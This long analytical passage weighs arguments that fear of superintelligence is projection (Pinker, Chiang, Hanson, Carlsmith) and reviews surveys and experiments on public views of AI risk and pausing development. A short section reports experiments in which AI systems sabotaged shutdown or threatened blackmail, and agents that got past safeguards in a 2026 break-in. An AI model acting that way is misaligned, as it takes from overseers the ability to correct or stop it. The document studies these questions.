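The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known charge of projection in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that some humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection produced both traits, but that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

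Pinker's objection is a good one against the robots in *The Terminator*, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which already includes Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence, under the name "orthogonality thesis". Bostrom's machine seeks power because power is useful for achieving its goals, which doesn't require a lust for power.

Pinker answers this version separately in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calling it self-refuting. He says it assumes that people smart enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI smart enough to rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what people meant. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a machine that pursued only paperclips "artificially stupid".

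The argument about blunders fails because a machine could fully understand what people meant and not care. People who use contraception usually know what sex evolved for, and they use it anyway. Such a machine could still carry out its plans even if we called it stupid. The argument about testing is stronger, since developers do test their systems. But a test shows how a system behaves while people can still correct it, and Bostrom worries about how it would behave once they can't.

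The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a related argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct or drive to dominate because they never went through natural selection. They also suggested that if humans had evolved from elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, we might not connect intelligence with dominance.

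The machine with the long calculation has a reason to disable its switch even though it has no survival instinct. In *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion of a later post by LeCun, one reader made the same point about animals, which often seek dominance as a way to get mates or food. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* makes a better argument for LeCun's side. It argues that training rewards task performance and never self-preservation, so there is no pressure towards organism-like drives. If systems also do nothing until someone gives them a task, they may never pursue any outcome persistently enough for staying switched on to matter. That would weaken instrumental convergence in practice, though probably less for systems that companies train to work on long tasks by themselves.

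LeCun has also pointed out that the smartest people are rarely in charge, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. That is true, but people are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains. We can learn little about a system that outperforms people at everything by comparing a clever employee with a duller boss.

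Yudkowsky had warned against anthropomorphism years before Pinker's essay, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He observed that people predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and that this goes wrong with a mind that isn't human. His example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which insect-like monsters carried off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find women attractive. The mistake can make a machine seem more dangerous or safer than it is. Expecting an AI to resent its makers is projection, and so is expecting it to become kind as it becomes wise. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, adding that it could use your atoms for something else.

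### Chiang on capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), thinks that technology executives are projecting their business methods onto AI. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang notes that technology start-ups also hope to grow exponentially and crush every competitor. He says that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

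The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that a resemblance doesn't show whether the feared thing will exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because both rely on the same physical process, but that is no reason to think fusion power is impossible. A company that maximises profit and a machine that maximises strawberries may likewise resemble each other because both pursue a narrow target.

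If anything, the resemblance between companies and superintelligence supports the warnings. Companies show that something can do great harm in pursuit of a target without malice, as some have by poisoning rivers, and that the people who set the target may struggle to change it.

Chiang's explanation also fits the history badly. Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener all discussed people losing control to machines, and none of them was a Silicon Valley capitalist. His explanation may still account for why the idea appealed to executives in the 2010s.

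Chiang later broadened his claim. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him saying that most fears about technology are really fears "about how capitalism will use technology". This may be true of much of the public, since polls find more worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous machines. But a machine that escapes its owners' control also endangers the owners, who have no commercial reason to want one.

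### Hanson on strangers and descendants

Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that people are "othering" AI, marking it out as a group to distrust and dominate. He attributes this partly to fear of change and partly to prejudice, writing that "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". He notes that most people now say they disapprove of treating even animals this way, while treating AI this way is becoming respectable.

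Hanson's evidence comes from recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he reports that people who feel partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring, and to credit peace among humans to goodwill. Hanson credits it to law and competition. He thinks a single attitude, partiality towards humans, best explains why these opinions cluster.

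Another explanation is that someone who concludes on other grounds that AIs will have very different goals would expect them to deceive people, and would feel more partial to humans as a result. Hanson grants that the influence can run both ways. The people he talked to were mostly well-known participants in the debate, so the pattern may not hold for the public.

He also argues that humans evolved to be wary of strange and powerful rivals, and that the advances of the early 2020s made human-level AI seem real enough to trigger that wariness. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls this wariness a mistake, because future AIs will be our descendants. He defines "genes" as whatever codes for behaviour, which for humans now includes culture as well as DNA. He argues that companies give AIs human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law so that people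 can work with them, and that AIs will pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help build. He compares fearing AI to forbidding people to leave Earth in case their descendants in space outnumber those at home.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that AIs inherit what people care about, so calling AIs descendants can't settle the question. Hanson's appeal to evolution is also weak. He writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over its descendants, but people have no duty to want what natural selection favours.

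Hanson has a better objection to the claim that training reveals nothing about what a mind will later want. He argues that human descendants will also change through selection and learning, so the same reasoning would show that they will become joyless and kill anyone weaker, which is absurd. A reader replied that most random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, though informed changes may not. On this view, human descendants are safer because people who care about them raise them. Hanson doubts that culture changes so carefully.

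### Speciesism and welcome successors

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against animals because of their species. Some technologists now apply it to people who prefer humans to machines. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism at a party.

The accusation draws on the view that machines could be worthy heirs to humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to outgrow humanity as children outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that AI would inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked why someone who would care about the future of a child made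 from their DNA would not care about the future of one they had built from electronic components.

The charge of speciesism would be fair if Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a machine with a life as rich as ours merely because it was a machine, but they don't. Hanson quotes them saying that a mechanical mind could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people carefully built it to. They think a machine built with current methods probably won't feel these things, so its takeover could leave nobody in the world to enjoy anything.

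Even a joyful successor would not justify killing the people who are alive now. Parents expect their children to outlive them, not to murder them. Enthusiasts often accept that a successor must meet some conditions. Daniel Faggella's interview series, which includes The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* with Hanson, is about how to define and create a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy.

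### Carlsmith's answer to Hanson

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about AI, but he takes Hanson's charge seriously. His essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, begun in January 2024, examines how agents with different values should treat one another. His shortest statement of the risk is that AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and "that's scary". Carlsmith admits that this argument is far from airtight, and it relies on the kind of unease that Hanson complains about.

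In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he reconstructs the charge in three steps.

1. Worried people fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or to create a future without value.
2. Neither of these things is more likely with AIs.
3. Therefore their greater fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism.

The charge of prejudice depends on the claim that AIs are no more dangerous, which is a prediction about machines. Hanson can't support that prediction by calling worried people prejudiced, because they are prejudiced only if it is true. Carlsmith adds that some differences justify fear. For example, if someone likes murder and you don't, you may reasonably want to keep him away from power.

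Hanson supports the prediction independently by arguing that companies will shape AIs to fit human jobs and that law will restrain AIs as it restrains people. He notes that working adults could rob and kill the retired, but the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next victims deter them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that a system that fits a job will have human values. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would hold once AIs had most of the physical power.

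A commenter on the essay defends Hanson on another point, arguing that clever people don't think of themselves as a group, so they don't band together to overthrow everyone else, and AIs might not either. AIs could side with different humans, and some could report others that were plotting. Someone else replies that this helps only if some of the AIs are reliably on our side. Otherwise, people may lose control whether or not the machines cooperate.

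Carlsmith concedes more to Hanson about the future of human values. Hanson thinks human values have always drifted, mostly for reasons unrelated to good argument, and will keep drifting even without AI. If so, our distant human descendants could also create a world that we would find horrifying or worthless. Someone who wants to control the values of AIs to prevent such a world seems committed to controlling the values of future people too. Carlsmith finds that prospect uncomfortable and thinks people who work on AI safety should too.

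Carlsmith still allows for trying to influence the future. We are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them, but beings who loved suffering would be equally glad that we hadn't prevented them. So he asks whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us after full reflection. Aristotle might, if someone could persuade him that slavery was wrong. Hanson's account leaves little room for such persuasion, because he doubts that reason had much to do with how values changed.

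### Does an unreliable origin refute a belief?

Hanson's evolutionary story is a debunking argument, an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. Its simplest form has two premises.

1. People fear superintelligence because humans evolved to distrust powerful strangers.
2. They would feel this distrust whether or not superintelligence was dangerous.
3. Therefore their fear is no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

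This reasoning is valid. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | danger) / P(evidence | no danger)

If people would be equally afraid whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, the fraction equals 1 and their fear leaves the odds of danger unchanged. The argument therefore gives no reason to think superintelligence is safe.

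Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of disaster, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks the argument from goals and resources is three times as likely to look this convincing if the danger is real as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. She also treats her own dread as evidence and doubles her odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. Once she accepts Hanson's explanation of the dread, she should go back to 25%. She would need a reason to doubt the argument itself to go lower.

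Fear could also distort how she judges the argument. A frightened person may find a doubtful premise obvious, or search for arguments until one sounds good. In that case the argument isn't independent of the fear, and she should give it less weight. She can check whether people who don't share the fear accept the same premises. Pinker, who thinks worry about a takeover is wasted energy, agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. Hanson agrees that AIs might displace humans, possibly by violence. Both reject other parts of the argument, but fear can't explain why they accept these premises.

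People also have motives for thinking that AI is safe. Turing suspected that many people deny machines can think because they dread the consequences. LeCun worked for a company that was spending heavily on AI, and researchers may not want to believe that their life's work could lead to catastrophe. If people would feel reassured whether or not AI was dangerous, their reassurance isn't evidence that AI is safe.

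Hanson applies this standard to himself. He writes that he is on the autistic spectrum, as he thinks Turing was, and that this plausibly makes him less horrified by strange minds but "doesn't obviously make me wrong". He is right, and being unusually horrified by strange minds doesn't obviously make someone wrong either.

### What AI systems have done since

Researchers can check some of the disputed steps by observing real systems. In experiments in 2025, they put AI systems into invented situations where the systems were about to be replaced or switched off. Some sabotaged the shutdown, and some threatened blackmail. The break-in by OpenAI's agents followed in the summer of 2026.

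These events count against the argument that AI systems won't resist shutdown because natural selection didn't shape them, since some have resisted it. They also weaken Pinker's case for relying on safeguards, because OpenAI built safeguards in and its agents got past them. Pinker wrote in 2015 that it was "bizarre" to think roboticists wouldn't build in safeguards, and that progress in AI was slow enough to leave plenty of time for correction.

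The events are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. Researchers designed many of the 2025 experiments to leave a system few options besides resisting, so the results are a poor guide to how often it would resist in ordinary use. The systems had also learned from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be shut down, and may have been imitating those stories. A system that copies such a story can still do damage, but its behaviour doesn't show that it worked out for itself that survival was useful.

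If imitation is the explanation, some human traits in AI systems are real, not projected. Bostrom expected that an artificial mind could be less like us than a space alien, but systems trained on human writing seem more like us than that. This lends some support to Hanson's view that AIs inherit our culture, although they seem to have inherited deceit and blackmail too.

None of these observations shows that a system could defeat people determined to stop it. It would need abilities well beyond those in the experiments, and its success would also depend on how many other systems people could use against it.

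## What changes people's minds about the risk?

A talk, an article or a few headlines can raise people's estimates of catastrophic risk from AI within an hour, usually by a few percentage points. Researchers have almost always measured opinions straight afterwards, so it isn't clear how many people still hold the new opinion a month later.

### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

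About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both anonymous surveys. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and the median rose by one range, from 50% to 70%. Most respondents (61%) didn't change their answer.

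Average confidence in these estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

People who had heard less about the arguments beforehand changed their estimates more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

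| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. People who have already taken an argument into account have little reason to change their estimates when they hear it again, and the fall among experts came from two people. The table therefore doesn't show that well-informed people found the case weak.

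The main limitation is that the audience chose to attend a talk arguing that AI might kill everyone. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, though that survey's question didn't include the assumption that companies would be unimpeded. Sceptics might have reacted very differently. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If they left early because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the talk's effect.

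### News stories and headlines

Other researchers have tested people who hadn't sought out the subject. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed each of 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten articles or videos. Alexia Georgiadis reported that their average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, the group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven other items. According to the group's *AI x risk in the news*, average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*.

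Participants in both studies answered the same question before and after a story about extinction, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Neither study had a comparison group. Georgiadis didn't measure how long the effect lasted, though she cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) dealt with these problems by comparing randomly assigned groups. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

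Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by chance on average even if all were false.

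The experiments mainly tested a common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In the first experiment, contrary to the complaint, people who read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and people in all its groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

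This is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. But people can rate as many dangers highly as they like, while newspapers have limited space and ministries have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

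### Arguments and counter-arguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a research group. Each person read one argument that AI threatens humanity and estimated the probability of human extinction or disempowerment before and after. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by only 1.3 points.

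Objections seem to have mattered more. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Luck alone would produce such a lopsided result about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, estimates rose on average. Estimates also rose at Harvard, where Soares could answer the objections Kestin raised. People may therefore react mostly to whether an objection gets a reply, but the two audiences differed in too many other ways to be sure. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see the argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply.

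AI Impacts also included a decoy. It introduced the text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. The decoy did little to raise people's estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. They may have meant, reasonably, that the claim about music was convincing. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to whether people thought a text had shown that AI was dangerous. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

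The arguments that raised estimates of the risk most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including one that compared AI to a second species. This order suggests that dread of an inhuman mind isn't what persuades people, but the ranking is rough because only about 45 people read each argument.

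### Human-like, alien and fictional machines

Writers often describe AI systems in human terms, and critics worry that this misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this concern on American Prolific users. They edited articles about chatbot technology and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

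Before and after reading these articles, 718 people answered questions about losing control of AI, responsibility for harm, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues compared the changes in their answers using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor here is the probability of the data if the wording has an effect, divided by the probability of the same data if it has none.

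There was evidence against the human-like wording having a meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control. The result for the other outcome was inconclusive. Years of exposure to the wording may still have an effect, but one session can't measure that.

Hou and colleagues compared human-like wording with mechanical wording, so their results don't show what happens when someone calls AI alien. An alien description could make a machine more frightening and also harder to believe in. Suppose that concern is roughly the product of the two:

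concern ≈ belief that it could happen × fear if it did

If describing a machine as alien raised fear from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale but lowered belief in the danger from 40% to 30%, concern, calculated as fear multiplied by belief, would stay at 2.4. A poll that measured only concern would show no effect, even though both fear and belief had changed. To test this properly, researchers would keep the machine's abilities and goals the same, describe it as alien, human-like or neither, and ask people separately how likely the danger is and how bad it would be.

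References to science fiction raise the same problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films such as *The Terminator* help people picture a loss of control but also make it seem like fantasy. They offer no experiment to support this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, and one answered that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". The experiment on alien descriptions could test how film references affect ordinary readers if half of them, chosen at random, also read a comparison with a film.

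### Do uneasy people accept the argument or only its conclusion?

A person who already finds thinking machines creepy might agree that superintelligence is dangerous without following the reasoning. On other subjects, people often accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. In a 1983 study of logic puzzles, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

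Hou and colleagues found a hint that something similar happens with AI. They gave another 97 people unedited articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards these readers thought much worse of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control, which is central to most arguments for the risk. The readers may have taken in the alarm more than the reasons for it. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

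The Harvard results are little help in judging whether unease at a machine's nature affects who changes their mind. People's estimates of the risk before the talk didn't predict who would, but estimating a risk is different from feeling that unease, and none of these studies measured the unease beforehand.

To settle the question, researchers could ask people how strange and frightening they find thinking machines, then return some weeks later with an argument. Half would read a sound version and half a version with an essential step missing. Both versions would reach the same conclusion. For uneasy people and for others, the researchers would then calculate:

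sensitivity to the argument = % convinced by the sound version − % convinced by the broken version

If uneasy people were convinced about equally often by the complete argument and the one missing a step, but other people were not, unease would be making up for the missing step. If both groups were equally sensitive to the missing step, unease might make people more willing to agree without making them worse at judging the argument. The researchers should also ask about each step, since people can reject a premise and still accept the conclusion.

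### Who persuades

In the Existential Risk Observatory's second study, more than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*. About half of the people who saw certain items from these outlets ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards, compared with about 30% of those who saw items from the less trusted Fox News. But each outlet ran a different story, so the stories, rather than trust in the outlet, may explain the difference. The Fox News video also raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by about 8 points, as much as the *Economist* article did.

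The first study shows how hard it is to explain these differences afterwards. A CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking was especially effective, and one reader of the study credited Hawking's reputation. Another reader pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with someone else, and that an article mainly about Hawking was not especially effective.

An appeal to experts may backfire. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the chance of extinction, while the participants' average was 24% before they read anything. A reader suggested that the experts' figure had pulled participants' estimates down towards it. The same appeal might raise the estimate of someone who starts at 1%.

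Campaigners are trying new messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. These view counts are evidence about how to reach people, but they don't show how many viewers were convinced.

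None of these experiments gave the same words to different speakers. A better experiment would randomly attribute the same warning to a scientist, the head of an AI company, a member of the clergy or a politician. Company heads would be the most interesting case because most Americans distrust them, yet a warning from them might carry extra weight, since they have a financial reason to call their products safe. The effect of clergy and politicians would probably depend on the listener's religion and party, so researchers would need to record both in advance.

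### Does familiarity reassure?

People can be familiar with AI from using it, knowing how it works, or having read the arguments about its dangers. These kinds of familiarity seem to go with different attitudes.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that those who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, since 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

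The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and they knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest. The correlations are also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

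Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings, three of them warnings about AI and one an ordinary magazine article about it. None detectably changed the experts' opinions. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the result fits the Harvard result, in which the people who knew the arguments best changed their estimates least.

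In public polls, heavy users of AI expect less harm from it than people who don't use it, but people who say they know a lot about AI are more likely to be very concerned. Before the talk at Harvard, people's familiarity with the arguments had no clear relation to their estimates. Overall, using AI seems to go with less worry, while learning the case for the risk probably causes somewhat more. To test both ideas, researchers could randomly assign people who rarely use AI to a month with a chatbot, a short course on the arguments for and against the risk, or neither, and question them again six months later.

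### From belief to action

People who accept that AI might end humanity may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, tested 18 campaign messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

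The method only compares messages with one another, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade some people to sign a petition. The results also don't show why it came last. People may not have believed it, or they may have believed it and felt helpless.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about a danger outside their experience. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a clear difficulty for the first explanation, because it was full of death and still helped to mobilise the public. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War, so the danger was real to them. If they are right, messages about AI escaping control should have become more persuasive after the break-in by OpenAI's agents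 in the summer of 2026. Repeating the test would show whether they have.

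## What do people want done about superintelligence?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and most think nobody should build superintelligence before proving that it is safe. Fewer support a permanent ban, about three in ten in the survey that measured it most directly.

### Never, or not until it is safe

Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults for that survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from an online panel. Respondents read descriptions of "superhuman AI", another name for superintelligence, and "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals and pursues complex goals independently.

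*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About 34% would allow it only after scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Views on expert-level AI were milder, with 17% choosing "never" and 40% wanting a halt until someone proves it safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either technology as quickly as possible.

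The 34% don't object to superintelligence as such, because a good enough proof of safety would satisfy them. People who are repelled by the machine's nature are probably mostly among the 30%, since no safety test would make a machine less inhuman. But some of the 30% may not mind the machine's nature and simply think nobody could ever prove it safe, and the survey didn't record which reason they had.

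The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns on this issue. Three days after releasing the results, it launched a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. One of the survey's answers was close to that demand. A sponsor can choose questions that produce a helpful result without falsifying anything. The survey's descriptions were fair in mentioning both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But respondents also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which is a disputed and alarming forecast.

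The survey also asked how advanced AI should be handled. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73% of respondents and opposed by 12%, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. The three most popular approaches included both regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, which companies mostly release without prior approval. Some respondents must have supported both, so these percentages partly reflect a willingness to agree with whatever is proposed.

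Bryson Gillette also asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and compared people by how many of 16 questions about current AI they answered correctly. The table gives the percentage who called each risk a good reason.

| Risk of superhuman AI | All adults | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66 | 79 | 48 |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66 | 77 | 52 |
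| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65 | 75 | 48 |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65 | 75 | 49 |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61 | 66 | 50 |

Low scorers gave almost the same answer about every risk, as if reporting a general feeling about AI. High scorers distinguished between the risks, and the one closest to a symbolic threat, the transformation of society and values, came last, nine points below the next lowest. The people who seem to have thought about it most consider danger and power better reasons for refusing superintelligence than the loss of a familiar human world.

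The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone who believes AI is dangerous for those reasons automatically scores higher. Their higher scores therefore don't show that knowledge makes people afraid.

### Slow down, pause or stop

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. The largest group, 47%, wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or had no opinion.

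Politico's poll earlier that month offered a starker choice between pausing AI development and continuing it. Blaze Media reports that 48% wanted to pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that each option came with a reason. The pause option said that AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, while the other said that advanced AI could bring important benefits. Telling people that AI is already good enough makes a pause seem like a small sacrifice. The wording also doesn't fit the views of people who think AI is far from good enough but too dangerous to keep developing.

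A third approach is to ask about superintelligence and the companies building it by name. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another Bryson Gillette survey, which polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so some of the 58% might accept superintelligent AI if a public laboratory built it.

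The results look inconsistent until they are lined up by what people were agreeing to.

| Poll | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | Stop AI completely | "Very few" |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks | 48% |
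| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, in The Straits Times | Slowing AI down would be a good thing | 55% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | 64% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% |

Offering a moderate option greatly affects how many people choose a pause. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down, and almost half did. Politico's respondents had no such option, so those who wanted a slower pace had to choose between a pause, no change and "don't know". Support for a pause in Politico's poll should therefore fall between Quinnipiac's 30% and its 77%, and it did. But the two polls covered different kinds of AI, which may explain part of the gap.

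Few people oppose a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 13% thought slowing down would be bad, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer.

### A ban against what?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) deliberately tested the effect of offering alternatives. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between two policies at a time. The institute favours regulating advanced AI, so its results need the same caution as the Future of Life Institute's.

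| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban was a temporary one on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer this ban to the alternative, and an opponent could truthfully report that only 21% do. If the same voters answered both questions, the number who would take a ban over nothing but wouldn't choose it over standards is at least

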